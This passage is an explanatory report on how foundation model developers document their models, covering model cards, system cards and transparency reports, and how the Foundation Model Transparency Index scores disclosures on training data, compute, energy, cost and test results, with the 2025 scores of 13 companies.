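# How much foundation model developers disclose: transparency indices, model card studies and system cards

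## What counts as transparency, and which documents are examined?

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that other people can adapt or build on for many uses. For example, by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 powered a tutor at Khan Academy, fraud detection at Stripe, an internal chatbot at the bank Morgan Stanley and a project to preserve the Icelandic language. OpenAI is the developer, the organisation that builds and releases the model. Khan Academy and the others are deployers, which use the model in their own products or services. A small set of companies builds the best-known models, and thousands of companies and millions of people use them.

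Most users of foundation models know only what the developer tells them. Developers publish model cards, system cards and reports, and since about 2022 researchers have checked these documents against lists of questions and reported the results as percentages and scores. The best-known effort is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators. Its founding paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), defines its subject as the transparency of developers' practices, measured by the information they share about their models. The meaning of any such score depends on which documents the researchers read and what they looked for.

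### Who reads the documentation

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an early list of model card readers, most of whom have a decision to make. Organisations decide whether to adopt a model, software developers design products around its predictions, and rival model developers compare results before training their own systems. Policymakers want to know how a system may fail people, and people affected by a model may use the card to seek a remedy.

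Deployers perhaps have the most immediate stake in transparency. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* advises them to assess, before they use a model, the risks of not knowing more about it, such as legal liability for behaviour they cannot explain or poor performance because they know too little about the training data. Large customers can presumably get some answers privately, but smaller institutions have less leverage. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) names hospitals, schools and public agencies among those that cannot see a model's risks or what changed between versions.

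### The documents

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card at a conference in January 2019. They intended it as a one- to two-page record that accompanies a trained model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people and the conditions that may change performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They had narrower models in mind than today's, and their two sample cards cover a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments. Their main demand was that developers break down test results by group, because commercial face-analysis systems had gone into use before anyone noticed how often they failed on darker-skinned women. They conceded that the training data section "may not be possible to provide in practice", and in that case asked for only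 a few details about the distribution of the data. A developer can therefore follow the template faithfully and still reveal little about what went into the model.

The name is also used for documents that draw little from the template. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, displays each model's README file (the introductory text that comes with software) under the label "Model Card". Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) note in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that the site does not check the file's content or structure.

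A system card is a developer's longer release document on a model and its safeguards, made up mainly of safety test results. According to Mamirov and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) by several outside organisations, biological risk assessments, cybersecurity stress tests and tests for deception. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 also includes studies of the model's internal workings and assessments of its welfare.

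Technical reports follow the form of a research paper. They describe how the model performed on standard tests and as much about how it was built as the developer is willing to disclose. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI openly withholds the training data and the model's size, citing competition and safety. In practice, these types of documents are not sharply distinguished. The 2023 Index accepts a model card, a system card or a technical report as "centralized model documentation".

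The transparency report came from social media, where Google published one in 2010 on governments' requests to remove content or obtain user information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, adapted the form to foundation models. Developers choose the topics in their system cards, but Bommasani and colleagues wanted someone else to set the same questions for every company in advance, so that no company could report only on topics that make it look good. They also asked for a single place of publication, a clear structure, enough context to interpret each figure, and the method behind it. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a transparency report addresses each indicator in turn. Fourteen developers supplied such reports for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). A year later only seven did, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues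 (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled the other six reports from public material.

Last, a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Unlike most of a model card, it consists of commitments about models that may not exist yet, so researchers can ask whether the developer kept them.

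### Presence, detail, accuracy and use

Researchers can measure four properties of a statement in one of these documents: whether it is present, how detailed it is, whether it is accurate, and whether readers can use it. A statement can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Training compute is one example. It is the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, and developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Suppose an invented developer, Northfield, releases a model and documents its training compute in one of four ways. The three columns on the right show how each way scores under three kinds of rule: a yes-or-no question about presence, like those Bhat and colleagues use; the three grades of Mamirov and colleagues; and the standard in the 2023 Index, which requires a figure to one significant digit and a clear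 statement of what it covers.

| Form | Northfield's wording | Presence | Three grades | 2023 Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (nothing) | No | Absent | 0 |
| Vague | "We trained the model on a large cluster, using substantial compute." | Yes | Mentioned | 0 |
| Exact | "The final training run used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting earlier experiments." | Yes | Detailed | 1 |
| Checkable | The exact sentence, plus: "The model has 70 billion parameters and we trained it on 12 trillion tokens. The run took 36 days on 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% of peak." | Yes | Detailed | 1 |

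None of the three rules separates the exact form from the checkable one, and a presence question does not separate either from the vague one. Real documents vary just as widely. Bhat and colleagues found a card on Hugging Face that described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is an older type of language model) without specifying what kind of Dutch text it could handle. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images gives the exact image dimensions and lists conditions in which the model may fail: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark lighting. Both cards count as describing the model's intended inputs.

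The extra sentences in the checkable form let an outsider redo Northfield's calculation in two ways, both of which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, accepts in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The first way uses the model's design. An ordinary language model performs about two operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) to process each token, or piece of a word, and about four more to learn from it. The total for Northfield's model is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 12 trillion tokens, or 5.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI does a longer version of the same calculation for a much smaller, early model and gets about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The second way uses the hardware. 4,000 chips running for 36 days of 86,400 seconds, at 40% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform 4.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within about 1% of the first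 result. A reader who knew the chips' peak speed but not the 40% would get 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two and a half times as much.

Such a match is evidence of accuracy but not proof, because Northfield could have invented the 12 trillion tokens and then picked a number of days to fit. Outsiders can count the parameters if Northfield has released the model's weights (the values of all those parameters), but they can't count the tokens. According to Bommasani and colleagues, social media companies that published transparency reports also rarely gave third parties enough access to validate the figures.

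A developer that publishes an accurate compute figure also needs to state what it covers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out the operations that went into discarded versions of a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count everything the developer uses upstream of the final system, partly to close loopholes around distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If Northfield had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on abandoned experiments, it could truthfully publish either 5 × 10²⁴ without them or 8 × 10²⁴ with them. The 2025 Index addresses this with two indicators, one for the final training run and one that includes research and development.

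The figure's usefulness depends on the reader. It would have been useful to an official applying the US executive order of October 2023, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, twenty times Northfield's total, but it is no help to a head teacher choosing a tutoring program. Even precise figures can mislead readers. Google put its Gemini model's result on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, directly beside GPT-4's, and Bommasani and colleagues object that this obscured a difference in method. Google had prompted Gemini to reason step by step, while GPT-4's figure came from ordinary prompting with five examples.

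### Transparency, openness and conduct

Transparency in these studies means information about a model, whereas openness means public access to the model itself, at least to its weights. An outsider with the weights can examine the architecture and run almost any test, but cannot find out where the training data came from, what the people who labelled it earned, or how many customers use the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored in the bottom half of the 2025 Index even though they released the weights of the models it assessed. Writer, which offers its model only through an online interface, finished in the top three. The two ideas overlap a little in the scoring, since releasing weights earns one of the 100 points.

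Transparency is also different from good conduct. Under the 2023 rules, a developer that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 but did not disclose it would not. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses this example to warn against reading the scores as a measure of responsibility. AI researchers also use "transparency" to mean explaining why a model produced a particular output, which the Index does not cover.

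### From documents to a score

In each study, researchers choose documents, write criteria, code each document against the criteria, and add up the results. Every step involves judgement, and some choices can change the result a good deal.

Researchers must also decide whether to count information in linked documents. Bhat and colleagues assembled 132 sets of model documentation from Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and company websites. They told their raters not to follow links to papers unless the main text made clear what specific information was there. Forty-five of the 132 linked to an academic paper without summarising its key information, so the contents of those papers did not count. The rule is defensible because a person choosing a model reads the card and probably not the paper. But Mamirov and colleagues search model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories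 together, and would give credit for much that Bhat and colleagues exclude.

Whether a disclosure is sufficient also depends on how the criteria are worded. For the 2023 Index, scorers assumed that outsiders could reproduce any evaluation on a standard benchmark. Wan and colleagues require the developer to publish the code and prompts, so a document that met the earlier criterion can fail the later one. They also tightened the indicator on capabilities because they decided that a description as broad as "text generation" was useless.

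Coding mostly leaves out whether the documentation is accurate. Bhat and colleagues first tried to judge how well each model card covered a topic, for example whether it described the model's scope accurately and clearly, but their raters could not agree. They switched to yes-or-no questions about whether information was present, knowing that these would not measure correctness. Even then, agreement in the second trial round reached only 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the three most disputed questions, agreement on those reached 0.73, and one author then rated the whole collection alone.

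In the 2025 Index, two people scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.73, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. If both scorers award points about a third of the time, they would agree on some 56% of decisions by chance, and 89.4% agreement would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.76. High agreement shows that the scorers read the rule in the same way, but it doesn't show that the developer told the truth. Mamirov and colleagues replace the human scorers with three language models that vote on each item, which let them grade 50 models for under $3. However, language models may well make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

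An overall score requires a judgment about what matters most. Bhat and colleagues avoid this by giving no card an overall score and reporting the share of cards that answer each question. The Index gives every indicator one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the team wrote for it. Mamirov and colleagues set explicit weights, with 25% of the total for safety evaluation and 20% for critical risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Northfield could gain up to nine points out of 100 in the 2025 Index by publishing everything about its compute, including energy and water. On the scale of Mamirov and colleagues, hardware and energy use together are worth three points.

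## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index produce a score?

For the 2025 edition, the Index team wrote the indicators in the first three months of 2025, sent them to reviewers, and contacted companies in late April. The companies and the team prepared reports in May and June. The team scored the reports over the summer, and the companies could then respond before publication in December. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the journal version of the founding paper, calls the Index a composite index, meaning one that researchers use to score or rank companies on something complex.

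### The indicators

Wan and colleagues define each indicator by a name, a short question, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a good answer. They drew up the 2025 list from recent research, changes in the industry and the lessons of earlier editions, and the Index's advisory board and several AI researchers reviewed it. Only nine indicators are the same as before, which complicates any comparison over time. The 100 indicators fall into three domains:

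| Domain | Indicators | Topics, with the number of indicators on each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data acquisition (12), compute (9), data properties (5), data processing (3), training methods (3), cost and staff organisation (2) |
| Model | 30 | Release (8), risks (5), measures in the model to reduce risks (5), model information (4), access (4), capabilities (4) |
| Downstream | 36 | Impact (7), monitoring after release (7), usage data (5), safeguards in products (5), acceptable use policy (5), model behaviour policy (4), accountability (3) |

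Training data accounts for 20 of the 34 upstream points and a fifth of the total score. Several of the data questions cover only a developer's five largest sources. Companies had disclosed nothing on some topics under the earlier, broader indicators, so the team narrowed the questions after talking to them. The team was also lenient about how companies identify their five largest sources.

### One indicator, two disclosures

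One compute indicator covers the energy a developer used to train the model. To earn the point, the developer must give a total in a suitable unit, usually megawatt-hours (MWh), to at least one significant figure. It must also describe how it measured or estimated the total and say whether the figure covers a single training run or other work as well.

IBM passed the indicator on training energy. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company estimates that it used 757 MWh to train Granite 3.0 8B. It multiplied 832,102 hours of chip time by 700 watts per chip, then by 1.3 to cover cooling and other data centre overheads.

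Meta did not earn the energy point, though it disclosed rather similar information. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* reproduces a table from the Llama 4 model card that lists 5.0 million chip-hours for one model, 2.38 million for another, and 700 watts per chip. The scorers gave it 0 because watts measure power, and the indicator is about energy. But a reader can multiply the total of 7.38 million chip-hours by 0.7 kilowatts to get 5,166 MWh. Meta evidently did much the same calculation to estimate its greenhouse gas emissions, for which it did earn the point. It reports 1,999 tons, or 0.387 tons per MWh, which is almost exactly the US average of 0.39 that IBM used for its own emissions.

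The zero has some justification, even if it looks pedantic. Meta describes its power figure as adjusted for the data centre's efficiency, but 700 watts is also the rated power of the chip alone, so the figure may leave out overheads. If it does, and Meta's overheads were as high as IBM's, the total would be about 6,700 MWh. Readers can't tell whether overheads are included, and Meta could have settled this by stating a total and the method behind it.

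Meta also submitted the 7.38 million chip-hours under the indicators for final-run compute, compute including research and development, training time, and hardware. It scored 0 on all four because it gave no figure in FLOP, no duration in days or weeks, and no number of chips. Under the notes on hardware, a developer earns no point for naming the type of chip without the quantity. IBM, which reported 768 Nvidia H100 chips, earned all four points.

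IBM's figures are not entirely consistent, however. Its compute figure is plausible, since 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens imply 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, within 2% of the 5.66 × 10²³ that IBM reports. But IBM also reports that training took 120 days, and 768 chips running for 120 days would total 2.2 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times its stated 832,102. Perhaps there were long interruptions, or IBM used fewer chips for part of the time. The figures also describe Granite 3.0, while Stanford CRFM (2025) lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship model. The scorers still awarded the points because IBM had supplied what the notes require.

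### When a developer does not have the information

A developer that rents its hardware may not know how much electricity it used, but it can still earn the energy point by explaining what information it lacks and why. Wan and colleagues adopted this approach for the 2025 edition, partly because of discussions with companies. They generally expect the developer to name whoever has the information, but the notes on some indicators are less strict.

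The indicator on data workers is one of these. It normally requires a developer to disclose the workers' pay, the main countries they work in, and what protections they have. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer states that it is not aware of the labour practices of the third parties that employed such workers. Writer does not name those third parties, but it still scores the point because the notes for this indicator require only that a developer admit it does not know.

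A developer can also earn points when a contract forbids disclosure or when it has nothing to disclose. IBM named Webhose as one of its data suppliers, said that their contract barred it from revealing the payment terms, and received the point for compensation. IBM also said that it had acquired no new data from human workers, and received three points covering the sources of such data, the instructions to workers, and their pay and conditions. A developer that does hire data workers has to document all three to earn the same points. IBM earned two more points by stating that it does not train on customers' prompts.

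The developer Writer scored 0 on the indicator for outside access to training data, even though it clearly explained that it gives no outsiders access, for reasons of confidentiality and security. The indicator requires that at least one independent organisation have access. A few indicators, including this one and the one on open weights, measure what a developer does as well as what it discloses.

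When developers get credit for admitting they don't know something, outsiders can hardly check whether the admission is true. A developer that would rather not know how its suppliers treat their workers also has little reason to ask. Still, readers learn more from an admission than from a blank, because they find out that the developer itself lacks the information.

### Companies and flagship models

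The team contacted 23 developers for the 2025 edition and scored 13. They looked for companies with prominent models and some variety in region, business and type of model. They left out universities and non-profits, whose practices differ from those of companies, and developers that had released no foundation model in 2025.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. According to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 30% of the companies contacted wrote reports, down from 74% in 2024. Of the other six, the team chose Anthropic and xAI because they were at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image models.

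Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and they have no score for 2025. One company replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to enterprises, and a third said that its team was too busy. xAI did not take part either, but it was still scored and received one of the lowest scores.

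The team scores each company on one flagship model. Each participating company consulted the team and chose its flagship as of May 2025, based on the resources that went into the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. OpenAI's was o3 and Google's was Gemini 2.5. Most indicators concern this model, so a company gets little credit for documenting its other models thoroughly. A minority, such as the one on whistleblower protection, concern the company as a whole.

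### Three ways of gathering information

For the 2023 edition, the team searched the internet for public information, following a set protocol. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) describe several problems with this method in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*. The researchers could miss information because companies scatter it over many sites. What they found had often been written for another purpose and related only indirectly to an indicator, so scoring it took more judgement. Companies had no opportunity to disclose more, and the search took a great deal of work. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues also question whether public information really amounts to transparency if a systematic and laborious search fails to find it.

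In 2024, the team instead asked each company for a transparency report. The team expected these reports to be complete, because a company knows its own model best and presumably wants every point it can get. Companies could also include previously unpublished information, which became public with the report. But the score now depends partly on how much effort a company puts into reporting.

In 2025 the team used both methods. The seven participating companies had four weeks to write their reports and could ask for up to two more weeks. For the other six companies, the team compiled reports from websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking team member handled documents not available in English. The team accepted only what a company had published itself. A newspaper's account of the source of a model's training data would not count, even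 if it were correct, because the company might not have confirmed it.

### An AI agent as searcher

While the team searched for information on these six companies, an AI agent also searched separately. The agent was a language model, Anthropic's Claude 4, with tools to search the web and read PDF files. It received the full text of each indicator and could make up to ten searches per indicator on the company's sites. Team members then compared its findings with their own.

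On average, the agent missed information that the team had found on 8 of the 100 indicators per company, and found additional information on 13. Misses ranged from 4 indicators for Midjourney and xAI to 16 for Alibaba, and additional finds ranged from 8 for Midjourney to 17 for Mistral. The agent had more additional finds than misses for every company except Alibaba, which had 16 of each.

The agent's advantage was almost entirely in the downstream domain, where it added information on 8.7 indicators per company and missed it on 2.7. Companies tend to spread downstream information thinly over many web pages. In the upstream domain the agent did worse than the team, adding information on only 0.5 indicators and missing it on 2.8. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream information is usually in a few long documents, such as model cards, that require close reading.

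The agent did not replace the team, because it returned a lot of text and often only an expert could tell which parts were relevant. The team ignored the agent's scores and used only the evidence the agent had gathered. The comparison is limited because the team judged its own work against the agent's, and extra information does not necessarily change a score from 0 to 1. Wan and colleagues do not report how many points the agent's findings added. The agent was built on an Anthropic model and also had to search for Anthropic's disclosures, but its results there were unremarkable. It missed information on 9 indicators and added information on 13.

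If experts overlooked relevant information on about 13 indicators per company in 2025, the 2023 team, which had no agent, probably overlooked a good deal too. Some 2023 scores may therefore have been too low, although companies had two weeks to point out omissions.

### Agreement between scorers

The two scorers work separately, then discuss each disagreement until they settle on a score. In 2025 they initially disagreed on 138 scores, so their agreement rate was 89.4%.

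Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often the scorers award points. Suppose that each scorer gives a point on 31% of decisions, with no regard to what the company has disclosed. Both would give the point 0.31 × 0.31 = 9.6% of the time, and both would withhold it 0.69 × 0.69 = 47.6% of the time, so they would agree on about 57% of decisions. Kappa is then:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.75

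The 31% is an assumption, because Wan and colleagues do not report how often each scorer awarded a point. It is probably close to the truth, since the average final score was about 41 and companies gained nearly 10 points on average after the initial scoring. At 41%, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa 0.78. The calculation also assumes that both scorers awarded points equally often, but this hardly matters, because kappa would be about 0.76 even if one of them had awarded the point in all 138 disputed cases.

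The same calculation gives a rough kappa for the earlier editions, using their average final scores of 37 and 58:

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Disagreements | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team | 148 of 1,000 | 85.2% | 0.68 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 206 of 1,400 | 85.3% | 0.70 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 138 of 1,300 | 89.4% | 0.75 to 0.78 |

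Agreement therefore improved in 2025 even after allowing for chance. The more specific indicators may have helped, as may the example answers, which led companies to write more uniformly.

These figures pool all the companies, even though scoring one can be very different from scoring another, and Wan and colleagues give no breakdown by company. xAI's final score was 14 points, and two people who each awarded 14% of points at random would agree 76% of the time. If the scorers agreed on 89.4% of decisions about xAI, the kappa for xAI alone would be only 0.56.

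The two scorers disagreed between 10 and 11 times per company on average. Many of these disagreements would cancel out in the total, since neither scorer is likely to have been stricter every time. Still, a different pair of scorers could easily have changed a company's score by two or three points, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

### The companies' response

The team then sent all 13 companies their scored reports, including the six that had not written their own. Companies had one week for a first reply, and many also exchanged emails and held video meetings with the team afterward. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. A few changes occurred because the team applied its criteria more consistently across companies.

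The average score was about 31 before the companies responded and 41 afterwards, so nearly a quarter of the points in the final average came from this phase. A company that doesn't reply can therefore miss out on a substantial number of points. Wan and colleagues thank staff at ten companies for engaging with them, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, which had not written reports. They name nobody at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Midjourney, whose final scores are presumably close to their initial ones.

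A company could gain a point in this phase by directing the scorers to information they had missed or by disclosing something new. The 9.71 points include both kinds of gain, so they do not show how inaccurate the initial scores were. The corrections also probably skew upward, because companies have an incentive to contest a 0 but not to report a point they received by mistake.

The team sends the reports to the companies for a last check, then publishes them with the company's answer, the score and the scorers' reason for each indicator. The first edition, in 2023, came with its scoring protocol and a justification for every score, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Anyone can reuse the data in the project's GitHub repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, with attribution. Readers can therefore change the weights of the indicators,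 for example to make energy use count for more, and recalculate the ranking.

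## What do the leading developers disclose, and what do they withhold?

The 13 companies in the 2025 Index averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last at 14.

| Company | Flagship model | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
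| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index team |

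These were the companies' flagship models in May 2025. Newer models have since replaced them all, so the scores don't reflect what the companies publish about their current models. Wan and colleagues released their paper in December 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. One passage in the December version gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, which differs from the table, but only the table's scores average to 40.69. The team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), also gives Meta the table's score of 31.

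IBM raises the average a good deal. The other 12 companies average 36, and seven of them scored between 26 and 46.

Companies with similar totals can disclose very different things. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but they received the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators, including just 10 on which both earned the point. DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for compute and three of the four for information about the model, while OpenAI earned none in either category. OpenAI earned five of the seven points for monitoring after release and all five for safeguards in its products, and DeepSeek earned none in those categories. OpenAI's disclosures would therefore be more useful to a deployer worried about misuse, and DeepSeek's to a researcher interested in how the model works.

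Wan and colleagues also break the scores down by topic:

| Topic | Average share of points earned | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 15% | 8 |
| Usage data | 25% | 6 |
| Compute | 26% | 4 |
| Impact | 29% | 4 |
| Data acquisition | 31% | 3 |
| Risks | 32% | 4 |
| Measures in the model to reduce risks | 37% | 4 |
| Model information | 38% | 6 |
| Capabilities | 40% | 1 |
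| Model access | 40% | 3 |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 4 |
| Model behaviour policy | 67% | 1 |
| Release | 69% | 0 |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 0 |
| Safeguards in products | 75% | 1 |

### Training data

Companies disclose least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer state the size. According to Stanford HAI, IBM is the only company that gives outside researchers enough detail to replicate its training data, and the only one that lets an outside organisation, such as an auditor, see it.

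In its report published by Stanford CRFM, IBM estimates that 80% of its non-code documents are in English and 2.3% are in French. It also estimates that 40% of the documents it acquired concern finance and business, which a bank choosing a model might want to know. However, IBM counted documents before deciding how heavily to sample each source, so readers can't tell what share of the 12 trillion training tokens concerned finance.

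Companies disclose somewhat more about how they acquire data, but only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned more than half of the 12 points. OpenAI earned one. Only IBM names the suppliers that license data to it: OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE and Scale. Journalists have reported many licensing deals by other developers, including one between Google and Reddit, but Google declines to name any supplier in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

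Google earned four of the 12 points. It earned one for explaining how it notifies users that it may train on their data, but it does not state which products that data comes from. It missed the point for listing its methods of acquiring data because it began its description with "for example", so the scorers couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

### Compute, energy and cost

IBM and Writer each earned all nine compute points. Nine companies disclosed who provides their computing power, and seven of them provide it themselves. On the other eight compute indicators, the 11 companies other than IBM and Writer earned 5 of a possible 88 points between them. Wan and colleagues add that the developers of the models with the highest training compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, disclose the least about it.

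Some companies disclose part of what an indicator requires. Google states that it trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips each and names the type of chip. Google scored 0 for hardware because it does not give the number of groups. It still discloses more about its hardware than OpenAI or Anthropic, since readers can work out that it used at least 17,920 chips.

IBM reports that developing the whole Granite 3.0 family took 5.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than nine times its figure for the final training run of Granite 3.0 8B. The larger figure includes the final training runs of other models in the family, so the ratio overstates the extra compute used to develop any one model.

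Ten companies disclose nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training, while IBM, Writer and Meta disclose some information. IBM estimates that it used 2.1 million litres of water, by multiplying its energy use by the 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour it measured at its data centre in April 2025. Meta earned a point for reporting that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons. It also reports a figure of zero tons, which takes into account its purchases of clean energy. A reader who saw only the zero figure might think that the training had used no fossil fuel.

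Only IBM and Writer disclose what their models cost. IBM estimates $10 million for Granite 3.0 8B:

- $4 million for processing data
- $2 million for experiments to find good training settings
- $2 million for the final run of pre-training, in which the model learns from the bulk of the data
- $2 million for post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, and the experiments that went with it

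IBM priced its chip time at a market rate of $2.25 an hour. The final run took 832,102 chip-hours, which comes to $1.87 million at that rate, so the cost estimate for that run is consistent with IBM's other figures. But the method seems to leave out salaries and the fees IBM pays for licensed data.

Writer reports a total of $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. It doesn't separate data processing from the rest, so only the two totals can be compared, and only roughly. Neither total helps outsiders much in estimating what Google or OpenAI spends on a flagship model.

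### The model itself

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on whether they disclose the most basic information about a model: its input and output types, size, components and architecture, or overall design. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for model information, according to the project's website. The five companies that release their models' weights, which makes size and design hard to hide, each earned at least three of the four points.

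Google describes the inputs and outputs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and states that it is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only some parts of the network process each token. Google does not disclose the model's size or specify the "refinements in architectural design" that it credits for improvements in training. It describes the model as the next in the Gemini 2.0 series, which does not make clear whether Google built it from an earlier Gemini model or trained it from scratch.

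Wan and colleagues find that model cards and technical reports generally omit even basic information about the model, and that deployers may learn only its inputs and outputs.

### Test results and the means to check them

Companies often disclose what they tested, and sometimes the results, but rarely what an outsider would need to check them. The Index has parallel indicators for capabilities, risks and the measures that reduce risks, and the number of companies earning each point falls sharply in the last column:

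| Subject | Lists what it covers | Publishes results | Publishes code and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Measures to reduce risks | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Every company except Midjourney published capability results. Google, for example, reports 83.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. For the indicator on code and prompts, Google provided only its safety guidelines and best practices, which aren't enough to rerun those tests. Small differences in how the questions are worded or the answers are marked can change a score considerably, so an outsider who gets a different result can't tell whether Google's figure is wrong or the method was different.

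Only AI21 Labs and IBM earned the point for reproducible capability tests. The standard was not especially demanding in IBM's case. IBM answered that outsiders can recreate its results with a public testing toolkit, but it didn't specify in that answer which settings it had used.

No company reports train-test overlap, which is how much of a model's test material was also in its training data. A model that has already seen a question may recall the answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 100-question test, and its developer reports that 9 of the questions were in the training data. Even if the model answered all 9 correctly, it got 71 of the other 91 right, or 78%, so the overlap would hardly matter. Readers can't make this calculation unless the developer reports the overlap.

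Google describes how it tried to remove test questions from the training data. It searched for shared sequences of words and passages with similar meaning, and also used a model to find leaks. But it does not report how much overlap remained. Google also uses its own unpublished tests, such as HiddenMath, whose questions are less likely to leak into the training data, but outsiders can't run these tests to check its scores. IBM admitted that it had not measured overlap for Granite 3 and promised to do so for Granite 4.

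#### Risks

Companies publish fewer results about risks than about capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for risk results, which requires exact figures at release for most of the risks the company itself lists. A company with a short list can therefore earn the point more easily. Google lists ten risks: six kinds of harmful content and four severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It published results for the four severe dangers but no exact figures for each kind of harmful content, so it scored 0.

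IBM lists seven risks, including deception, violence and substance abuse. It earned the point by reporting a score for each on AttaQ, a public test that IBM created. None of the seven specifically concerns weapons or cyberattacks. A reader would learn more about those dangers from Google's disclosure than from IBM's, even though IBM reported scores.

IBM discloses more about how it uses its results. It does not release any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, where higher scores are safer, and the seven scores it reports average 0.85. Seven companies, including IBM, disclose such thresholds.

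Five companies name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. IBM also discloses that it pays Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer for red-teaming, and that both firms deliver their findings directly to IBM. It gives operators of public leaderboards early access to its models, sees the results first, and may then decide not to publish them. IBM's leaderboard results warrant some caution, because the company may have published only the favourable ones.

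#### Measures to reduce risks

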